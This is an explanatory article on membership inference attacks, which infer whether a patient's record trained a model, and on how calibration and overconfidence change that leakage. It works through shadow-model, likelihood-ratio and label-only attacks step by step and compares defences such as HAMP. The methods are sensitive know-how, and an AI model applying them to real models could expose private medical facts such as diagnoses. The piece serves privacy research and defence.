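# When a model's well-calibrated confidence leaks what it was trained on

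## Confidence, calibration and membership inference

Many machine-learning models attach a probability to each answer so that users know how far to trust it. An outsider can sometimes use the same probability to infer whose records the model was trained on. Suppose a hospital runs a model that predicts from a blood test whether immunotherapy will work for a cancer patient. The model usually gives its prediction a probability of about 73% for people whose blood values resemble Anna's, but for Anna it gives 97%. Models tend to give higher probabilities on records from their training data, so the 97% is some evidence that Anna's record was there, although her case may simply be clearer than the others. Everyone in that training data had cancer, so the 97% is also some evidence that Anna did, which the blood test alone did not reveal.

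In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study in *Nature*, Moritz Knolle and colleagues used membership inference, which tries to determine whether a person's data was used in training, to attack diagnostic models built on seven medical datasets. The attack identified some patients as contributors almost perfectly, even where its average performance over all patients was close to guessing. The Technical University of Munich published an accompanying statement, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). Some researchers expect this leak to shrink when a developer makes a model's confidence more accurate, while others expect it to grow.

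### From raw scores to calibrated confidence

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as diagnoses. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits for three diagnoses are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest probability, 0.844, is the model's confidence in its answer.

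Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that such answers are right 84% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a developer sorts n predictions into groups Bₘ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

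ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A model makes ten predictions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%. Three of the first five are correct, so accuracy is 60% and the gap is 30 points. Four of the other five are correct, so accuracy is 80% and the gap is 20 points. The ECE is half of 30 plus half of 20, or 25 points. The model is overconfident on the first group, where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident on the second. Over all ten predictions, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, a net overconfidence of 5 points. The ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction, so two models with the same ECE can err in opposite ways. It is also an average, usually over records outside the training data, so it can't show whether the confidence reported for any one patient is accurate.

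Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. A network with 110 layers was overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Their explanation, which also matters for privacy, is that training minimises a loss, a penalty that falls as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly every training record correctly, further training can still lower the loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 100%. The overfitting (fitting the training records too closely) then appears in the probabilities rather than the error rate. In one training run, the error on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose.

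Developers have two common ways to lower confidence. Temperature scaling, which is applied after training, divides all logits by one constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 2 turns the logits 3, 1 and 0 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities into 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Confidence drops from 84% to 63%, but the top diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The developer picks the temperature that best fits a set of held-out records. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compared models both before and after temperature scaling, because uniform overconfidence can mask other differences between them.

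Label smoothing changes the network during training, whereas temperature scaling only rescales a trained network's output. An ordinary training target gives the right class 100% and every other class zero, and a network can always get a little closer to that by widening the gap between the right class's logit and the others. A smoothed target might give the right class 90% and spread the other 10% over the remaining classes, so raising confidence beyond 90% increases the loss.

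### What an outsider gets to see

Few services expose logits. Some return the probability of every class, so a model with 100 classes returns 100 numbers per query. Others return only the top score, which is the probability of the predicted class. Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and some interfaces return the probability the model gave each token, usually as a logarithm.

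A chat user without that access can still ask a language model how sure it is. The reply, such as "fairly certain" or "80%", is called stated confidence. The model generates it like any other text, so it need not match the underlying token probabilities. A refusal such as "I don't know" gives even less information. At best it indicates that confidence fell below some level, and a model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, such as a safety rule.

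### Membership inference, and when it does harm

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker may query the model and must then say which kind of record it received.

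In this game the attacker already holds the record, including the correct label. According to the TUM statement, a real attacker would need access to the model (perhaps through a hospital network), the patient's data (perhaps from an earlier cyberattack) and enough computing power to run their own models on similar data. The attacker learns whether the record was in the training data, and the harm depends on what that implies. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the plainest case, in which a model is trained on patients with one disease, so membership reveals the disease. TUM adds a hypothetical case in which an insurer learns that a former cancer patient's data was used to train a tumour model and charges that patient a higher premium years after recovery. An insurer would learn much less from membership in a model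 trained on every admission to a large hospital.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that generates sequences of medical codes. They argue that the degree of memorisation does not always match the risk to the patient. Revealing a low white blood cell count does far less damage than revealing an HIV diagnosis. Developers of useful models also cannot prevent one kind of inference. If a model has learned a real link between a symptom and a disease, anyone can apply that link to anyone with the symptom, whether or not that person contributed data. Shokri and colleagues therefore limit the question to what people risk by letting a developer use their records.

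That risk comes from the change a single record makes to the model's output. To measure this change, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients in a dataset. For every patient, they compared the 100 or so models trained on that patient's records with the rest. On tabular hospital records, a random forest (a model that averages the outputs of many decision trees) gave significantly different probabilities for 93.5% of the training records. The share was 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Knolle and colleagues identify this shift as the signal that membership inference exploits. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about training, keeps the same shift within a set limit. Hospitals are vulnerable because, as *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous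 Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out, their patient cohorts are often small and models trained on small cohorts memorise more.

### The shadow-model attack

An attacker cannot retrain the hospital's model without Anna's record to see what changes. Shokri and colleagues instead used shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. Because the attacker trains these models, they know which records were in the training data.

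The attacker first gathers data resembling the target's training data. Real records from the same population work best, but Shokri and colleagues also succeeded with synthetic ones. In one variant, they started from a random record, changed a few features at a time, and kept each change that raised the target's confidence in a chosen class. Model inversion, which rebuilds typical training inputs, uses a similar search. Each synthetic record took about 156 queries. The attacker then trains the shadow models, if possible on the same commercial platform that produced the target. Shokri and colleagues used between 8 and 100 shadow models in their experiments.

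Next the attacker queries each shadow model with that model's training records and an equal number of records it was not trained on. Each query returns a full list of probabilities. The attacker labels the lists from training records "in" and the rest "out", then trains a separate classifier for each class, called an attack model, to tell them apart. Finally the attacker sends Anna's record to the real target and feeds the list it returns to the attack model for her record's class, which outputs "in" or "out".

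Shokri and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. Against a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 types, 93.5% of the records their attack called members were members (its precision), and it found over 99% of all members. When the attack used synthetic records generated with the target model, precision stayed near 90%, but it found only about half the members. They also attacked a model that predicted the main procedure of hospital patients in Texas from diagnoses, injuries and demographic details. Precision exceeded 70% for half of the 100 procedures and 85% for over 20 of them.

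Overfitting explains much of this. The shopper model was right on 99.9% of its training records and about 66% of new ones. The attack failed on a census model with almost no such gap (84.8% on training records, 84.2% on new ones). But one model from Amazon's platform had a wider gap than Google's and still leaked less, so Shokri and colleagues concluded that the type of model also matters.

### Adjusting for how hard a record is

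A high probability is weak evidence of membership when the record is easy. Almost any competent model will give 99% to a typical case of a common disease, so an attack that relies on confidence alone will label the patient a member even if the record was not in the training data. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attributes the many false alarms of earlier attacks to such records. In its method, the attacker computes a membership score for the record on the target model, for example the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and subtracts the average score from one or more typical models trained on similar data. The difference is small for an easy record, which scores high on every model, and large when the target is far more confident than comparable models.

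*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports an attack on a language model trained on clinical notes. Using the model's loss alone, the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 66% of the time. Comparing the model with a reference model trained on published medical research raised that to 90%.

Watson and colleagues call the procedure "difficulty calibration", and the name has stuck. The procedure adjusts the attacker's score for the difficulty of the record and leaves the target model unchanged, so it is unrelated to calibration in the sense of Guo and colleagues. "Difficulty adjustment" is a clearer name. Attack papers also use "calibrating" a threshold to mean choosing one. A claim that calibration strengthens membership inference may therefore have nothing to do with whether a model is right 80% of the time when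 it reports 80% confidence.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues took the adjustment further. Records differ in how confident a model is about them without having trained on them, and also in how much training on them changes that confidence. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) estimates both for each record separately:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record in question and half without it. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256.
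2. The attacker asks each shadow model for the probability p of the record's correct class and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values follow a bell curve fairly closely.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models. Each needs only a mean and a variance.
4. The attacker queries the target, converts its probability in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
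5. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member.

Suppose that for Anna the "out" models average 1 on the converted scale, which corresponds to 73% confidence, and the "in" models average 3, or 95%. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's model gives 97%, which converts to about 3.5. At that point, half a standard deviation above the "in" mean and two and a half above the "out" mean, the "in" curve has a height of 0.352 and the "out" curve 0.0175. The ratio is about 20, so a confidence of 97% is about twenty times as likely if Anna's record was in the training data. For Ben, an easy case, the "out" models average 3.4 and the "in" models 3.6. The same 97% lies equally far from both means, so the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about whether Ben's record was in the training data.

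The full attack needs new shadow models for each new target record. An offline version needs less computation because it trains only "out" models, in advance. It estimates how often a model trained without the record would be at least this confident, which for Anna is 0.6% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version identified at most a fifth fewer members than the full one when one non-member in a thousand was wrongly identified as a member. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that both versions use only the confidence in the correct label, not the full list that Shokri's attack model uses.

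### Why a good average can mislead

A common summary of an attack is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect attack 100%. For Anna's two curves the AUROC is 92%, which is the chance that a random model trained with her record gives a higher confidence than a random model trained without it. The attack is much weaker if the attacker will tolerate only one false accusation in a thousand. The target's confidence must then exceed 98.4% (4.09 on the converted scale), so the hospital's 97% would not be enough. Only about 14% of the "in" models reach that threshold.

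The second figure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while mislabeling very few non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by this rate, and they compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users without error and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless in practice.

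Something close to this happens with real attacks. The simplest one calls a record a member if the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold, the same for all records. Against a model trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, it was right about 60% of the time. Yet among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where the attack was most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Its successes were at the other end: records with a very high loss were reliably non-members. Such an attack can clear people, but it cannot credibly accuse anyone. Carlini and colleagues ran it beside several others on the same models:

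| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with a trained attack model | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Difficulty adjustment by subtraction | 59.1% | 1.3% | 70.1% | 5.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

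On CIFAR-100, the subtraction method has the lowest accuracy of the four but finds more than three times as many members as the original shadow-model attack.

The chance that an accusation is right also depends on how rare members are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members. An attack that catches 60% of members and wrongly accuses 40% of non-members makes 600 correct accusations and 39,600 false ones, so 1.5% of its accusations are right. An attack with LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures makes 84 correct accusations and 99 false ones, so 46% are right. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) measured this percentage for models with standard protections against overfitting. The attacker had to choose the threshold using shadow models, since a real attacker has no labelled members of the target to tune it on. On CIFAR-10, with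 a threshold meant to admit one false accusation per 100,000 non-members, on average 91% of accusations were right when 10% of candidates were members, and 67% when 1% were. The 67% figure varied widely between target models.

Even the true-positive rate is normally an average over records, so it can hide how vulnerable the people most at risk are. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which the average true-positive rate was 4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the rate for the most exposed record was 99.9%. The *Nature* study found the same pattern among patients, and attacks were disproportionately successful against underrepresented groups. Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that privacy has little meaning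 if it only works on average.

Figures for single records can be too high because researchers usually draw all their shadow training sets from one limited pool, often taking half of it each time. The sets overlap, so the models vary less than they would if each were trained on fresh data. Jälkö and colleagues calculate that with half the pool in each set, the estimated variance can be as little as half the true variance. The two curves then look narrower and better separated than they are, and for a record like Anna's, an AUROC of 92% would come out as 98%. Their simplest correction divides the estimated variance by the fraction of the pool left out of each set. This can overcorrect, because some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training rather than the choice of data.

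## The view that overconfidence is the leak and calibration reduces it

In the LiRA example, training on Anna's record raised the models' average confidence from about 73% to about 95%. On this view the extra 22 points are overconfidence, and better calibration should remove them, leaving the attacker little to measure.

Ordinary training makes a network more confident on the records it was trained on than on others. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, argue that nearly all membership inference exploits this difference, whatever the attacker measures. Some attacks test for high confidence or low loss. Others test for low entropy, which means that the model puts most of its probability on a few classes. Even a label-only attack, which uses the model's answers but not its confidence, exploits the difference. It alters a record slightly and checks whether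 the answer changes, since larger alterations are needed to change the answer when the model is very confident.

Their example is Purchase100, a set of shopping records that Shokri and colleagues also attacked. An undefended model's average confidence was more than 25 points higher on training records than on new ones, and an attack identified over 14% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

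### A theory of the attacker's advantage

Meiyi Zhu and colleagues put the view into mathematical form in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*. Their attacker queries a classifier once about a record whose correct label is known, then decides whether the record was in the training data. The attacker does not know the rest of the training data, so the model's confidence is a random quantity whether or not the record was included. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for random guessing.

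To calculate the advantage, Zhu and colleagues need a distribution of confidence for each hypothesis. They use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to 100%. It has one positive parameter per class. A class's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all of them, and a larger sum means that the lists vary less. Three quantities then fix the parameters:

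- The inherent uncertainty of the data (aleatoric uncertainty) is 1 − p\*, where p\* is the true probability of the record's label. If half of all patients with exactly Anna's blood values respond to treatment, p\* is 0.5 for a patient who responded, and no amount of data will improve on that.
- The uncertainty from limited training data (epistemic uncertainty), written e here, is the reciprocal of the parameter sum. With little data, the model depends heavily on which records it happened to receive, so its confidence varies more from one training set to the next.
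- The relative calibration error Δ is the excess confidence of models trained with the record, as a fraction of the true probability:

Δ = (average confidence with the record − p\*) / p\*

The parameter for the correct label is p\*/e without the record and (1 + Δ)p\*/e with it. In both cases the parameters for all classes sum to 1/e, and the other classes share the remainder equally.

In their standard case, p\* is 0.5, Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.25. The correct label's parameter is 2 out of a total of 4 without the record and 2.4 with it, so average confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Both confidence distributions have a standard deviation of about 0.22, more than twice the gap between their averages, so they overlap heavily. An attacker who sees only the confidence in the correct label does best by guessing that a record is a member whenever that confidence exceeds about 0.56. This correctly identifies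 58% of members and wrongly flags 40% of non-members, an advantage of 18 points.

Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the advantage that holds for any threshold:

advantage ≤ √( D(out‖in) + D(in‖out) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an average observation from one distribution counts as evidence against the other. The limit is loose. In the standard case it permits an advantage of 46 points, well above the 18 that the best attack achieves. It is useful mainly for the direction in which it moves as the three quantities change. The attack's AUROC, which follows from the same distributions, moves in the same direction:

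| Case | Average confidence without the record | Average confidence with it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| Calibration error of 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| Calibration error of 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| True probability of 25% | 25% | 30% | 57% |
| True probability of 75% | 75% | 90% | 77% |
| Limited-data uncertainty of 0.05 | 50% | 60% | 74% |
| Limited-data uncertainty of 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 60% |

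A larger calibration error moves the two averages further apart, so the attacker learns more from each observation. Greater inherent uncertainty brings them closer together. With a calibration error of 0.2, a label with a true probability of 75% gains 15 points from training, but one with a true probability of 25% gains only 5. Part of this effect comes from expressing the error as a fraction of the true probability.

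Uncertainty from limited data widens both distributions without changing their averages. In Zhu and colleagues' formulas, e cancels out of the average, although they write that this uncertainty also lowers average confidence. The wider distributions weaken the attack because an unusually high confidence could more easily have come from a model trained without the record.

This part of the theory should not reassure a hospital with few patients, because the result holds the calibration error fixed while the training set shrinks. In practice, models trained on small cohorts tend to memorise more, which would raise the calibration error on their training records and could increase the leak overall.

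### What the simulations tested

Zhu and colleagues checked the Dirichlet assumption on two image classifiers. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers on 4,000 images from CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned VGG-16, a larger pre-trained network, on 4,000 images from STL-10, another ten-class benchmark. For each model, they fitted one Dirichlet distribution to the outputs on training images of a single class and another to the outputs on test images of that class. The fitted curves followed the observed confidence closely. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because the theory describes a single record across many possible training sets, whereas the fits pool many different images.

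The remaining results come from simulation. Zhu and colleagues chose values for the three quantities, drew confidence from the assumed distributions and calculated the attacker's advantage. The advantage rose with calibration error and fell with both kinds of uncertainty. It also fell when the model returned only a set of likely labels. The same trends held when the attacker had to correctly identify 99.9% of non-members.

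They did not retrain any models at different levels of calibration. In the simulation, the calibration error is the distance between the two average confidences, so the leak was bound to grow with it. This measure is narrower than ECE because it covers only models trained on the record in question. The theory shows how much a given excess of confidence helps an attacker, but it can't show that lowering a real model's ECE will also reduce that excess.

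### HAMP: training a model to be less sure

Chen and Pattabiraman changed how real models were trained. Their defence, HAMP (High Accuracy and Membership Privacy), has three parts, two of which act during training.

HAMP begins by replacing the usual training targets with soft labels of high entropy. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when one class has 100% of the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 0.8, and HAMP builds a target whose entropy is at least that fraction of the maximum. With 100 classes and a threshold of 0.8, the right class gets about 34% and each of the other 99 gets about 0.7%. The right class still has the highest probability, so the model can learn to pick it. Ordinary label smoothing is much milder. In the same experiments, the smoothed labels that gave the best accuracy had between a fiftieth and a fourth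 of the entropy of HAMP's labels.

HAMP also adds an entropy regularizer to the training loss:

loss = KL(soft label ‖ prediction) − α · entropy(prediction)

The first term penalises predictions that differ from the soft label, and the second rewards uncertain predictions of any shape. The constant α sets the balance between them.

The third part acts when someone queries the trained model. HAMP also feeds the model a random input, such as an image of random pixels, and replaces the real probabilities with the ones from that input. It assigns them so that the classes are ranked from most to least likely as before. Suppose the real output for three classes is 85%, 5% and 10%, and the random input yields 20%, 30% and 50%. The user receives 50%, 20% and 30%. This hides the model's original confidence without changing its top answer.

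Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP on five datasets: Purchase100, Texas hospital records, location check-ins, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran nine attacks, including LiRA with 128 shadow models trained under the same defence, and reported the most successful one in each case. On average, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Accuracy fell by 0.46 points on average and by 1.1 points at most. They also removed parts of the defence one at a time on Purchase100:

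| Parts of HAMP in use | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.9% | 14.4% |
| Soft labels | 94.6% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Regularizer | 98.1% | 81.1% | 3.4% |
| Output replacement | 99.4% | 80.9% | 8.5% |
| Soft labels and regularizer | 91.1% | 81.2% | 1.9% |
| All three | 91.1% | 81.2% | 0.4% |

The row with soft labels and the regularizer is the best evidence here for the view that overconfidence is the leak. Training the model to be less confident cut the attack's success by a factor of more than seven, before HAMP altered any outputs, and did not reduce accuracy on new records. But accuracy on the training records fell by eight points, so the model was also fitting those records less closely, and lower confidence may not explain the whole drop in the attack's success.

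Stronger settings greatly reduce accuracy. With the soft-label threshold at 0.9, which assigns the correct class a probability of only about 20%, accuracy on Purchase100 dropped to 66.7% and the attack's success barely changed. Making the regularizer ten times stronger reduced accuracy to 33%.

### Calibrated or underconfident?

HAMP would be a direct test of the calibration view if its models were well calibrated. Chen and Pattabiraman do not report ECE, but they do report average entropy, and that puts a ceiling on average confidence. With 100 classes the maximum entropy is 4.605. The defended Purchase100 model averaged 4.490 on new records, which is possible only if its average confidence was about 9% or less. The model was right 81% of the time. The same calculation for all five datasets gives:

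| Dataset | Entropy on new records, undefended | Entropy with HAMP | Maximum entropy | Highest possible average confidence with HAMP | Accuracy with HAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 0.576 | 4.490 | 4.605 | 9% | 81% |
| Texas hospital records | 0.771 | 4.495 | 4.605 | 9% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.020 | 4.157 | 4.605 | 21% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.226 | 2.029 | 2.303 | 38% | 86% |
| Location check-ins | 0.567 | 2.847 | 3.401 | 35% | 56% |

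All five models were severely underconfident. On Purchase100, confidence was at least 72 points below accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 72%. By comparison, the overconfident network of Guo and colleagues had an ECE of 16.5%.

Replacing the outputs makes the confidence score worse for anyone who relies on it. Clear and borderline cases both receive scores that came from random inputs, so the score no longer indicates which answers are likely to be right. Temperature scaling could not restore that information. Chen and Pattabiraman acknowledge that the scores may become less useful but argue that the ranking of the classes still has value.

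HAMP therefore shows that a model can leak less when it is far less confident than it should be, but not that the leak shrinks when confidence matches accuracy. The attacker's success depended on how much the model's outputs differed between training records and new ones. On Purchase100, the difference in average entropy was 0.187 in the undefended model and 0.006 with HAMP. A perfectly calibrated model could still have a larger difference than HAMP's.

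### When softer targets leave the difference in place

Label smoothing also discourages extreme confidence, yet it can make the leak worse. On the Texas hospital records, Chen and Pattabiraman found that smoothing raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.3% and also raised the share of members found from 3.9% to 5.6%. They argue that a network can overfit smoothed targets just as it overfits ordinary ones. It learns to match the smoothed targets closely on its training records but not on new records, and the attacker learns to recognise that pattern.

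*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) similarly concluded from experiments on CIFAR-10 that label smoothing can help training while leaving the model more open to attack. In the same experiments, a standard regularization penalty at moderate strength gave an accuracy of 89.6% and an attack AUROC of 58%. Making the penalty five times as strong reduced the AUROC to 50%, no better than guessing, but also reduced accuracy to 59.7%.

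In *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) also revise this view, arguing that leakage depends on the spread of a model's losses over its training records as well as on their average. When those losses are close together, an attacker can use a threshold to pick out the training records, but when they are widely spread, more of them overlap with the losses on new records.

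Their analysis starts from the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If p averages 1 − ε over the records and has variance σ², the average loss is at least

ε + ½(σ² + ε²)

This loss is convex, meaning it rises more and more steeply as p falls, so training that minimises it tends to shrink the variance along with the average error. Focal loss, a variant that gives less weight to records the model already classifies confidently, is even more convex. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, it produced a higher average loss on training records than the usual loss did, but a narrower spread. Liu and colleagues expect that narrowing to increase the risk, even though the model's average confidence on its training records is lower.

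Their remedy adds a concave term, such as −exp(p), which favours a wider spread. In one comparison, this cut the advantage of a loss-based attack from 29.7% to 18.4% without reducing accuracy. The argument applies most directly to attacks that use one threshold for all records. LiRA tests each record separately, so a wide spread across records should hinder it less.

### Attacks that ignore confidence

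HAMP's low leakage figures depend heavily on the attacker using the confidence score. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) rebuilt HAMP on CIFAR-10 and tuned it for maximum privacy at 88% accuracy. They set the soft-label threshold so high that the labels gave the correct class a probability of about 11% and each of the other nine about 10%. Against this version, standard LiRA identified 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

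They then built a label-only attack. For each target image, the attacker queries 18 versions, made by flipping it and shifting it by up to four pixels, and notes which ones the model classifies correctly. A simple classifier, fitted to the same 18 results from shadow models, turns the pattern into a membership score. HAMP preserves the model's answers, so replacing the confidence doesn't stop this attack. On ordinary images, the label-only attack found nearly three times as many members as LiRA.

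The weakness was much larger for unusual records. Aerni and colleagues gave 500 images random wrong labels and put each one in the training data of half their models. A model that has not trained on a picture of a dog labelled "truck" will normally answer "dog", so the answer "truck" is strong evidence that it memorised the record. The label-only attack found 28.5% of the mislabelled training images at the same false-positive rate. A model trained with DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, leaked 2.7% at about the same accuracy, although it used too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

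Chen and Pattabiraman had also tried label-only attacks, but on ordinary records. HAMP's training weakened those attacks. On CIFAR-100, an undefended model was right on 64% of altered training images and 46% of altered new ones. HAMP reduced the first figure to 55% and left the second almost unchanged, which halved the gap. But an average over ordinary images is weak evidence about a mislabelled one, because the model can give the expected answer for that image only by memorising it.

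Aerni and colleagues also ran LiRA directly on the trained model's scores, before HAMP replaced them. It found more than twice as many mislabelled members as the label-only attack, so training towards almost equal probabilities had left more than half of these members exposed. LiRA can identify members without high confidence, because a small difference between the scores of the "in" and "out" models is enough if scores vary little within each group.

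More recent evaluations can still miss leakage that a label-only attack finds. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) compares HAMP with a newer defence that adds noise to outputs, but all six attacks it lists, including LiRA, rely on the model's scores.

*United We Defend* (2026) also uses soft labels, in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Its defence withholds some records from training and later restores a few to recover accuracy. Only those few get soft labels, because they tend to be atypical and easy to attack. Each label gives the correct class the probability the model already assigns to it, rather than a fixed low value, and an entropy term discourages the model from becoming more confident. This comes closer than HAMP's uniform reduction to removing excess confidence where it arises,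 but the method doesn't tie the labels to how often the model is right.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, reproduced the 28.5% result in their own implementation. They attribute it to HAMP erasing the model's confidence but not its tendency to give memorised answers. Their alternative scores the training records during training and drops the most anomalous ones, about a tenth of the data in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The same label-only attack then found 0.95% of the mislabelled members, because the model had largely lost the chance to memorise them.

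## The view that overconfidence hides training data and calibration exposes it

Suppose the hospital's model gave 99% to almost every patient, including people whose records it was never trained on. A 99% for Anna would then be no evidence that her record was in the training data. If the developer made the model less certain only about new patients, a 99% would suggest that the patient's record was in the training data.

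Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that most modern networks are overconfident, like the first model. They see overconfidence as a natural defence, because an attack that looks for high confidence will wrongly identify many non-members as members. A developer who corrects the overconfidence gives up that defence. Hintersdorf et al. also consider a case where false accusations matter more than missed members, in which someone who suspects a company of training on stolen data might want to use an attack as evidence in court.

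### Why a large enough input looks like a member

Their theorem concerns networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number δ. Because there are finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually enters one that extends to infinity and stays there. From that point on, the logit of class i has the form

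zᵢ(δx) = δ · aᵢ + bᵢ

As δ grows, the gap between the class with the largest aᵢ and the others grows linearly, and the softmax exponentiates it. If two classes have equal constants and their values of a differ by 0.1, confidence is 52.5% at δ = 1, 99.3% at δ = 50 and 99.995% at δ = 100. An attack that labels every input above a fixed confidence threshold as a member will therefore mislabel almost any non-member that is scaled up far enough. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie for the largest aᵢ.

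The proof also covers attacks that apply a threshold to entropy, but not attacks that use a trained neural network to make the decision. It has limited practical relevance because real images have a maximum pixel value and nobody would multiply Anna's blood values by 100. The theorem shows that a network can be almost certain about an input it never trained on, but experiments are needed to find out how often that happens with realistic inputs.

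### False alarms on unfamiliar and synthetic images

Hintersdorf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an EfficientNetB0 and a small convolutional network on 12,500 CIFAR-10 images each. They also took the larger ResNet-50, already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained it further on 8,232 images from Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. For each target model, the attacker had one shadow model with the same architecture and settings but different training images, and used it to tune three attacks. The first labels an image as training data if the target's highest probability for it exceeds a threshold. The second does so if the entropy of the probabilities is below a threshold. The third uses a small neural network to classify the image from its three highest probabilities.

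They then ran the attacks on images that were certainly not in the training data. Some came from other photo collections, and some from a generative network that produces synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Others were test images with shuffled pixels, or with values multiplied by 255 to check the theorem. The highest-probability attack wrongly accused these shares of them:

| Non-member images | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetB0 |
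|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Synthetic CIFAR-10 images | 51.6% | 55.8% |
| Cat faces | 44.9% | 52.4% |
| STL-10 | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| House numbers | 6.3% | 20.8% |
| Shuffled pixels | 58.4% | 19.2% |
| Values multiplied by 255 | 99.8% | 91.0% |

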